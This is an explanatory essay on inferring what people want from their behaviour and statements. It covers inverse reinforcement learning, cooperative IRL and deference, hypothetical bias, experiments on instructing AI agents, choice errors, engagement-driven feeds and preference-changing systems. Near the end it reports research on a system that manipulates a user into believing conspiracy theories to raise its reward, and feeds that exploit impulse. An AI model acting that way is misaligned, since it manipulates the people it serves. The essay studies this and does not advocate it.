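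Watching the same person in another environment is better evidence. When the supplier sends worn engines, a few months of records will distinguish the thrifty manager from the tinkerer. Watching a less patient person with the same reward will also distinguish them. If γ were 0.4, a thrifty manager would replace a worn engine 36% of the time and a tinkerer 96%, because the cost a month later would no longer cancel the bonus for replacing. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

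*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test, which a computer can run, for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". With n states, the observer builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, with one column for each state in each environment. The reward can be recovered, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns.

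Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully. Some variables, such as the weather, change in a way that depends only on their own past. A bus manager may love rain, but he can't cause it, so his love of rain never affects his choices. This gap is harmless for an assistant that can't affect the weather either, but it could matter for a more powerful system that controls something its teachers could not. They also give conditions under which a partly identified reward still leads to the best behaviour in a particular new environment.

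An observer who can set up the environments needs less data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities can learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible from a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Real experimenters have a limited set of environments. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cycle through the available environments until they have a rough estimate of the reward, then request demonstrations in the environments where they expect to learn most. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five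 times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

### Separating goals from irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the observer has to infer that as well. The paper uses the term "planner" for a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour, and the planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

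Any reward can be part of such an explanation, because some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. Three extreme explanations fit everyone. Applied to the bus manager, they are:

- He cares about nothing. His planner produces the same routine whatever the reward is.
- He wants to perform exactly the actions he performs, each for its own sake, and never looks ahead.
- He hates every action he performs, and his planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

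Any sensible explanation of behavior also has an opposite that fits equally well. If the manager's actions fit a fairly competent planner who wants reliable buses, they also fit someone who wants breakdowns but plans, just as competently, for the opposite of what he wants. Watching him in more environments does not help, because both explanations predict the same actions in all of them.

Preferring simpler explanations can't rule out any of the three extreme explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. One can use any explanation, however sensible, to work out what the manager would do in every state. A few more lines of code then turn the result into any of the three, so they are never much more complex than the simplest explanation available. The mirror image adds little complexity too, since it needs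 only two minus signs.

The argument that the sensible explanation is more complex is less rigorous. Such an explanation has to specify the size of each bias, and these details are intricate. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to separate the part of each price that reflects a preference from the part that reflects the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this argument as a conjecture, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". But even the weaker claim is a problem, since an observer who can't tell a reward from its negative can't safely act on either.

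People still infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. The paper concludes that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. It calls these normative assumptions and compares the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Asking the manager what he wants could supply the missing information, but his answer supports the sensible explanation only if the observer assumes that he usually knows what he wants and says so. Without that assumption, his answer is just another action. The assumption is mild and most people would accept it, but it doesn't come from the data.

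### Assumptions about how people plan

In practice, researchers choose a model of human planning and hope that it is close enough. Most assume that people are noisily rational, as the logit rule implies. Others model specific departures from rationality, such as overweighting the present or risk aversion. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) report in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* that their method could recover an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent acted poorly by its own standards, and could then find behaviour that served those preferences much better.

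Some errors in an observer's model of the bus manager are more serious than others. Misjudging how noisy his choices are only rescales the inferred rewards, as it did Ana's utilities, and leaves the best action unchanged. Misjudging his patience can change the best action. Suppose a thrifty manager has a γ of 0.4 and replaces worn engines 36% of the time. An observer who knows the running costs but assumes a γ of 0.9 will infer a replacement cost of about 7.8 points, when the true cost is 6. An assistant planning with a γ of 0.9 would keep worn engines indefinitely if it used the inferred cost, but would replace them if it used the true one.

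Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each of the standard models can tolerate. They expect every realistic model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. In an earlier experiment that they cite, wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes their more pessimistic theoretical result that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward.

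Villin and colleagues reach a more encouraging result. Their guarantees still hold when the person departs from their model, with an extra error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal. The two results are compatible, because a reward can be wrong and still lead to nearly the right actions. But the guarantee is reassuring only for someone who is already close to optimal, such as an expert operating a robot, and offers much less for an ordinary person making decisions about her pension.

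Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a model to infer a reward directly from behaviour, even when that behaviour is far from optimal. This training requires examples with known rewards, so the method replaces the assumption about human planning with an assumption that new people make mistakes like those in the examples.

People's planning also changes as they gain experience. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their behaviour followed a fixed rule. Someone new to a city might take a slow route to work for a month before finding a better one. A method that assumes fixed behaviour could wrongly infer from that month that they prefer the slow route. The paper instead aims to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, without assuming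 that they are noisily optimal.

### Letting the person help

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the problem in which the person knows that the machine is trying to learn from her. It is central to Russell's view of how AI systems should be designed. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

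This gives the human a reason to teach. A bus manager who ignored his robot assistant might spend the day on buses with new engines, where he has no decisions to make and the assistant learns nothing. If he wants it to do the job well later, he should show it some borderline cases, even if other work is more urgent. The best behaviour in the game can therefore differ from what an expert would do alone, and a robot that interprets a lesson as ordinary work will draw the wrong conclusions from it.

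Uncertainty about its goal also gives the robot a reason to defer. Suppose the assistant is considering a replacement that it thinks has a 60% chance of gaining the manager 5 points and a 40% chance of losing him 10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the replacement and he vetoes it if it would lose him points, the average rises to 0.6 × 5 = 3. The same group used similar reasoning in 2017 to argue that a robot uncertain about its goal will let a human switch it off.

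The benefit of deferring depends on how good the manager's judgement is. If he makes the wrong call 20% of the time, letting him decide is worth 1.6 points. If he is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the assistant would do better to drop the idea without asking. So the assistant still needs a model of how his decisions relate to what he wants, and the game does not remove the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

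The assistant also has to remain uncertain. If it were sure that the replacement was worth 5 points, it would gain nothing by asking. A wrong model of human planning can make it certain in this way. As the records accumulated, an assistant that misjudged the manager's patience would become more confident that a replacement costs 7.8 points and see less reason to check with him.

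## Asking people or watching them choose

Someone who delegates a decision to an AI agent can describe what she wants or let the agent infer it from her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Her past bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers, but only if she had turned some down.

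Economists have long had to choose between the same two kinds of evidence, revealed preferences and stated preferences. A stated preference is what someone says she prefers, without having to live with the choice.

### Why economists distrust statements

Suppose a council asks a resident how much she would pay to stop a developer building on a local wood. If she likes the wood and doesn't expect a bill, she has a reason to name a large sum, since it may help to save the wood. She may also not have thought about what she would have to give up to pay it. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias.

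Experimenters measure the bias by comparing hypothetical answers with real payments for the same good. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 such studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. The factor depended on how the experimenters asked, whether the good was public or private, and whether people were paying for it or being paid to give it up. A later analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found a factor of 2.

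Averages can exaggerate the usual size of the bias, because a few comparisons show enormous gaps. When James Murphy and colleagues analysed 28 studies in 2005, they found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35. At that ratio, someone who says she would pay £27 actually pays £20. Because the ratio varies so much, an observer can't correct a stated value by dividing it by a standard number. Researchers who study language models' own preferences have a similar problem, since most of them rely on the models' stated preferences, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes.

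### When there are no choices to watch

Nobody buys clean air for a city or the survival of a rare bird, yet a government deciding whether to protect them needs some idea of what they are worth to people. According to *Explaining disparities between actual and hypothetical stated values*, which extends List and Gallet's analysis, this need spurred the debate over hypothetical bias.

Other goods have prices that are hard to interpret. Dangerous jobs pay more, so an economist might try to infer from wages how much people value a longer life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, explain why such estimates are unreliable. The jobs differ in other ways, the people who take them have unusual preferences, and people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. They argue that revealed preferences are therefore not automatically better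 than stated ones.

Abdel Haq and colleagues instead wrote short biographies and asked a sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They varied income and age at death at random, so the answers showed how much income people would trade for extra years of life without asking them to think about probabilities. They also gave the same choices to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and its answer predicted a person's answer better than another person's answer did. But participants did not have to live the life they picked, so the model was predicting stated preferences.

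### Making an answer count

A question is incentive-compatible if answering truthfully is in a person's interest. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published an incentive-compatible way to ask people how much they value something. A participant names the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her number, she buys the mug at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

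Suppose the mug is worth £6 to her and every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. If she names v, her average gain is

(1/10)·∫₀^v (6 − p) dp = (6v − v²/2)/10.

Her average gain is highest, at £1.80, when she names £6. If she names £9, she will sometimes pay more than the mug is worth to her, and her average gain falls to £1.35. It is also £1.35 if she names £3, because she misses some bargains.

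When participants make many choices, experimenters usually pick one at random and carry it out. Someone who obeys the independence axiom will then treat each choice as if it were the only one. Someone who makes Allais-type choices may not, because a guaranteed £3,000 in a question with a one-in-25 chance of being picked amounts to a 4% chance of £3,000. Experimenters generally assume that people still consider each question separately.

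These designs work only if the experimenter can deliver what the participant chooses, which is difficult with answers from a language model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people typed how much they would pay to move from the worse of two answers to the better one, and those amounts also showed how strong each preference was. The researchers could not easily charge people and supply the better answer, so they used the stated amounts, citing Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different. That evidence comes from other goods, though, and few people have had to decide what a slightly better answer is worth.

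### Written instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang tested which kind of evidence helps an AI agent more. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and had them choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs.

For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the first 13 choices, the other received only the instructions, and both predicted the 13 new choices. The participant's bonus came from a lottery that either she or one of the agents had chosen in the second set, so she had a reason to inform both agents well. Ellis and Huang excluded people who wrote nothing informative or pasted in text, which left 267 participants.

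| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices have a statistically significant but small advantage over the participants' own instructions, at less than half a prediction out of 13. The agent seems to have used the choices well. A standard expected utility model with logit noise, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new choices.

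As few as two choices were enough to match the written instructions. Suppose, for example, that Ana's utility from £x is xᵃ, where a smaller exponent means she is more averse to risk. If she takes a certain £40 over an even chance of £100, her a must be below about 0.76. If she also takes the even chance of £100 over a certain £30, it must be above about 0.58. An agent can then predict that she will take an 80% chance of £60 over a certain £40, because anyone with an a above 0.55 would. The questions have to be difficult enough that people answer them differently. Two choices in which one lottery was clearly better raised accuracy only to 68%.

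The agents that used Claude's instructions did about as well as those that saw the choices, so written instructions can contain the necessary information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and used "expected" and "value" seven times as often. Ellis and Huang conclude that the participants' difficulty was in putting their preferences into words. However, Claude was summarising choices the participants had already made, so its success does not show that an agent could do without those choices.

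Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that GPT-5.4 predicted no more of the choices with its own instructions than with people's (71%). With Claude's instructions it predicted 74%, so the benefit of having an AI write the instructions depends on how well it writes them.

### Who should write and who should choose

Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and written instructions for 28%, while the rest were tied. These figures may overstate how much people differ. The agent given past choices and the agent given instructions disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so a few choices decided which one predicted better. If the agent given past choices had the same 57% chance of being right in every disagreement, for every participant, it would still predict better for just under half of them and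 worse for about 30%.

The participants' Allais-type choices are better evidence of a real difference between the two agents. Among people who made no such choices in the first set, the agents did about equally well. Each additional Allais-type choice lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that someone who maximises expected utility only has to describe her attitude to money, while others also have to describe how they weigh probabilities.

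Participants also chose which of the two agents to delegate to. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than chance. Part of this is probably luck, since nobody can foresee how three close decisions will turn out. But many participants also misjudged how well the agents would perform. Those who picked the agent based on their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their choices overestimated its advantage.

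The design makes the comparison less clear, because the first 13 choices affected a participant's bonus only through the agents, and she knew that an agent would learn from them. She was in effect giving it examples, much as a rater does when she compares answers for a reward model. A shopper's past purchases would better show what she chose for herself, but she would have made them in more varied circumstances.

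### Differences in skill

Ellis and Huang's participants had different attitudes to risk, so some were harder to describe than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) removed this difference by giving everyone the same goal. Their participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used car, once as buyer and once as seller. Without a deal, the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000 and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000. A sale at $19,500 would leave the buyer $2,500 better off and the seller $1,500. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and their bonus grew with their gains.

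Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical representation of the text they wrote explained 63%. If everyone had been equally good at instructing the agents, results would have differed only because of randomness in the language model. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, and using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Because buyer and seller were dividing a fixed $4,000, a participant who lacked it often lost money to one who had it.

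People can also misjudge what good instructions look like. In a negotiation competition that MIT Sloan describes, many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

Past choices would not necessarily solve this problem. An agent that imitated a poor negotiator would make the same concessions she does, whereas it could learn her goal from even a clumsy instruction to get the best price. The agent could also ask questions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then used their answers to instruct agents that traded real goods for them. An interviewer could ask the traveller about layovers even if she had not thought to mention them.

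### Beyond lotteries

Choice data work unusually well for lotteries because a few numbers describe each option completely. The new questions in Ellis and Huang's experiment also closely resembled the old ones. Answers from a language model differ from one another in many more ways. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data on 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated answers from 21 models. The strongest predictor of a rating was the answer's length, which the survey had not asked about.

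What people say they care about can look uninformative because the observer has misunderstood what they meant. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities predicted their ratings when each model's qualities were measured by other participants' impressions of it. When qualities were instead measured from the text of the answers, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on it. Some of these text measures were poor. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

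For many tasks, people have no relevant past choices. A patient deciding about an operation may never have faced anything like it, and a manager who commissions a long report may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) studied tasks like the manager's by asking 16 professionals to write specifications for long, ambiguous projects. It argues that people will still need to communicate what they want as AI systems improve. Thirteen lottery choices and a short paragraph are a poor guide to how well people will do this.

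People can also give reasons when asked, and those reasons matter when circumstances change. Suppose Ana has always booked the cheapest flight. If she did so because she was a student, an agent should reconsider once she has a salary, but if she would rather spend the money on a good hotel, it should keep booking the cheapest flight. Her past bookings are the same in both cases, but she could explain her reason in one sentence.

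An agent that has both kinds of evidence must decide what to do when they conflict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, a difference they think reflects how the models were trained. By their measure, Claude relied on the instructions too much, because the choices were a better guide to what participants chose later. But this measure treats those later choices as correct. If a participant wrote that she always wanted the higher average payment and then misread a question, an agent that followed her instructions would score worse for avoiding her mistake.

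## Choices that misreport what people want

An agent that learns what someone wants from her choices will mistake her errors for preferences unless it can tell which choices were errors. Behaviour alone cannot identify them, since any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors. But an observer has good reason to suspect an error when a person's choice changes with something she herself would call irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, a pre-ticked box, or whether the decision takes effect today or next week.

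### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with almost equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

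Participants first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If a single ranking lay behind both answers, the bet someone chose would also get the higher price. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 broke this rule at every opportunity: whenever they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Two further experiments asked for buying prices instead, or played the bets for real money:

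| Experiment | Participants | Safer bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safer bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that bet. Carelessness alone is unlikely to make reversals so much more common in one direction. Indifference doesn't explain them either, because people in the first experiment rated their preference for the safer bet as equally strong whether or not they later reversed it.

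Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds influence her more. In the first experiment, prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott didn't believe the effect was real. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports their experiments, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered many ways the effect could be an artefact, including weak incentives, confusion, and participants' suspicion of experimenters who were psychologists. The reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) recount, and seemed to be more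 common when real money was at stake, although later researchers have questioned that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In 1996 James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals by having people repeat their decisions in a market. Practice and feedback may therefore make reversals less common, but few people get either before choosing a career or a pension.

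The reversals might still have come from violations of the independence axiom, since the usual method of eliciting prices is only sure to work for people who obey it. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) rejected both that explanation and circular preferences. They concluded that the reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots, giving payoffs more weight when they have to respond with a sum of money. Similarly, a developer who asks raters to price each of an AI's answers could get a different ranking from one who shows them answers in pairs, and neither ranking is obviously the true one.

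### Defaults and delays

A choice can also depend on what happens if a person does nothing. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had changed its pension plan. Employees used to have to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Among employees with similarly short tenure, 37% had joined under the old rule and 86% were members under the new one. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept both the 3% rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Some of the automatically enrolled employees would probably have saved more if they had had to choose their own rate.

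People who joined the company in 1998 and people who had joined a year earlier probably both wanted to avoid the paperwork, or took the default as advice. Their records are therefore weak evidence of how much either group wanted to save. Read as revealed preferences, the records would imply that the 1998 group cared far more about retirement than the earlier one.

Someone may also plan one thing and do another when the time comes. Economists call this present bias if it happens because she gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose a student has to split 90 dull tasks between two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work grows with the square of the number of tasks. Deciding a week ahead, she would do 45 on each day. If she decides on the first morning and gives the next day's unpleasantness 0.8 times the weight of today's, she chooses the number of tasks to do today,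 t, that minimises t² + 0.8(90 − t)². She therefore does 40 tasks on the first day and leaves 50 for the second.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested this with students in Berkeley and published the results in 2015. Participants divided tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates. They decided once in advance and again on the first date, and either decision could be the one that counted. On the first date, they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned. When they divided money between dates, their choices hardly changed, so a test that used only money would have missed most of the effect.

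The researchers then offered participants a way to make their earlier decision more likely to count. About 59% accepted when it was free, though few would pay for it. Those who accepted had shown more present bias on average. They had noticed a conflict between their plans and their actions, and they favored their plans. Their choice is better evidence of a mistake than inconsistency alone, because the judgment comes from them rather than from an observer.

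### Three ways to handle unreliable choices

Suppose Ana's employer lets her contribute 0%, 3%, 6% or 15% of her pay to a pension. If she has to sign up, she never gets round to it and contributes nothing. If her employer enrols her at 3%, she stays at 3%. If she has to write down a rate before she can start work, she writes 6%. An AI assistant that manages her money has seen all three outcomes and has to work out which rate she wants.

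Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. They separate the options from the frame, which is any feature of the situation, such as the default, that affects a choice but should not matter to the person's welfare. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second, in any frame, when the first is available. Ana never chose 15%, so every other rate ranks above it. The rule does not rank 0%, 3% and 6% against one another, because she chose each when the other two were available. The assistant could reject a proposal to save 15% but would have no basis for choosing among the other three rates.

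Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her situation. If the assistant ignores the two cases in which Ana kept the default, only her choice of 6% is left. If it then learns that the form gave 6% as an example, it might have to discard that choice as well. The inferred preference therefore depends heavily on which choices the analyst discards.

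Other behavioural economists try to reconstruct what a person would choose if she were fully informed, attentive and in control of herself, which requires a model of her errors. Suppose Ana would pay £60 to avoid filling in the form, and each month outside the plan costs her £50 later on. If she gives everything after today half its proper weight, signing up now costs her £60, while signing up next month seems to cost only 0.5 × (60 + 50) = £55. So she waits, and next month she makes the same comparison and waits again. With the correct weights, waiting a month would cost £110 and she would sign up at once, so an assistant using this model would enrol her.

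But Ana would also fail to sign up if she had expensive debts to pay off first, or expected to leave the job within weeks. In either case, correcting her supposed bias would override a sensible decision. The assistant needs more than the record of her contributions to distinguish these cases from bias. A request for help with saving, or an attempt to commit herself in advance, would be useful evidence.

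Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to reconstruction itself because, they argue, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal what the inner agent wants. Psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention, memory and comparison, and these explanations don't require the person to have a coherent ranking of the options. Information and patience might help Ana see what 6% would cost her now and pay her later. They would not settle how she should weigh a more comfortable life at 30 against one at 70, and without the form's example she might have no particular rate in mind.

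On this view, the assistant should stop looking for Ana's true rate. Sugden has argued elsewhere for judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, which here would mean making it easy for Ana to join, leave or change her contribution. But the employer still has to pick a default rate, and her opportunities are much the same whether that rate is 0% or 6%.

The students who wanted to bind themselves to their earlier plans seem to have had a settled preference that something else interfered with, as reconstruction assumes. The gamblers fit Infante and colleagues' argument better, since they stated a strong preference for one bet and then a higher price for the other, and nothing in their answers identifies either response as a mistake.

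In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that any correction, such as excluding choices made under distorting conditions, relies on a judgement about what counts as a distortion, and that this judgement has to come from outside the preferences. That judgement is sometimes easy, though. Ana's failure to fill in a form, for example, is plainly weak evidence about how she wants to live in old age.

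### Feeds that learn from clicks

A social media company makes this kind of inference billions of times a day. Its ranking algorithm predicts which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger over, and shows her more of them. Companies have a financial motive to keep people watching, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could serve them badly. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

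In their model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She looks at items one after another, and for each one she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While she is still interested, an item is worth v on average to her reflective self. After each item she stays interested with probability q. With probability p, her impulsive self reacts to an item by moving straight on to the next before her reflective self can decide to stop.

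A visit therefore has two phases. She is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net value of v − W each. After that, her impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding these up gives

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self decides whether to open the site at all, and won't if the value would be negative. With W = 1, v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, the numbers are:

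| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, a user's visits get longer but become less valuable to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform changes only how moreish its content is, the content that maximises engagement leaves her with a value of exactly zero. If the platform then makes the content slightly more moreish, she quits without warning, as heavy users sometimes do.

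The platform could also have lengthened her visits by showing her content that holds her interest for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 12/13, she again looks at 13 items, but the visit is now worth 3.9 to her. From the length of her visits alone, the platform cannot tell this improvement from the change that left her with nothing. In practice the two changes often go together, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be enjoyable. The value of a visit can then rise with engagement at first and fall later, so neither maximising nor minimising engagement is a safe rule.

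In the model, the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is an assumption about welfare, of the kind Infante and colleagues question, and it is easier to accept when the person regrets an evening of scrolling than when they don't.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

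Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Both sets of tweets came from the same users' feeds, and the recent ones came only from accounts they followed, so their choice of whom to follow is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

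Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wishes can therefore reinforce one-sided reading. But the pool was tiny, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

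*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of engagement mislead the algorithm. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

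Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so it may treat a reply written in disagreement as strong evidence that the user wants similar posts. But the researchers analysed only 961 engagement events and did not test whether replies cause the mismatch. If they do, a platform could correct part of it by changing how it interprets replies, without a theory of anyone's true preferences.

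Companies could also look at decisions that leave more room for reflection. Milli and colleagues describe a system that learns from when people return to a platform, on the grounds that returning is better evidence of what they value than staying is. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit.

### When the system changes what people want

All of these corrections assume that the person has some preference that the system doesn't change. But a feed, or an AI assistant that someone talks to every day, may change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions to allow for this. In the extended model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and a reward function R_θ that depends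 on it. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores it at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, so no single course of action is best for both.

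Recording Bob's state more accurately does not help, because the system could know exactly how each version of him would score every outcome and still have no way to decide which scores to use. Nor do the numbers settle it. Replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that someone hates at first and later loves, and the mathematics can be identical, although many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a fault in each:

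| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The current self, moment by moment | Changing her pays off if her new self is easier to please |
| The final self | Any influence is acceptable if she approves at the end |
| The initial self | The system holds her to old preferences, or makes her later self miserable |
| The selves she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her to change for the better, and may still influence her badly |
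| The current self, with any influence on her preferences forbidden | Often only inaction is left |
| The current self, looking one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
| A self that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which self that is |
| Every self she could become, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | Often only inaction is left |

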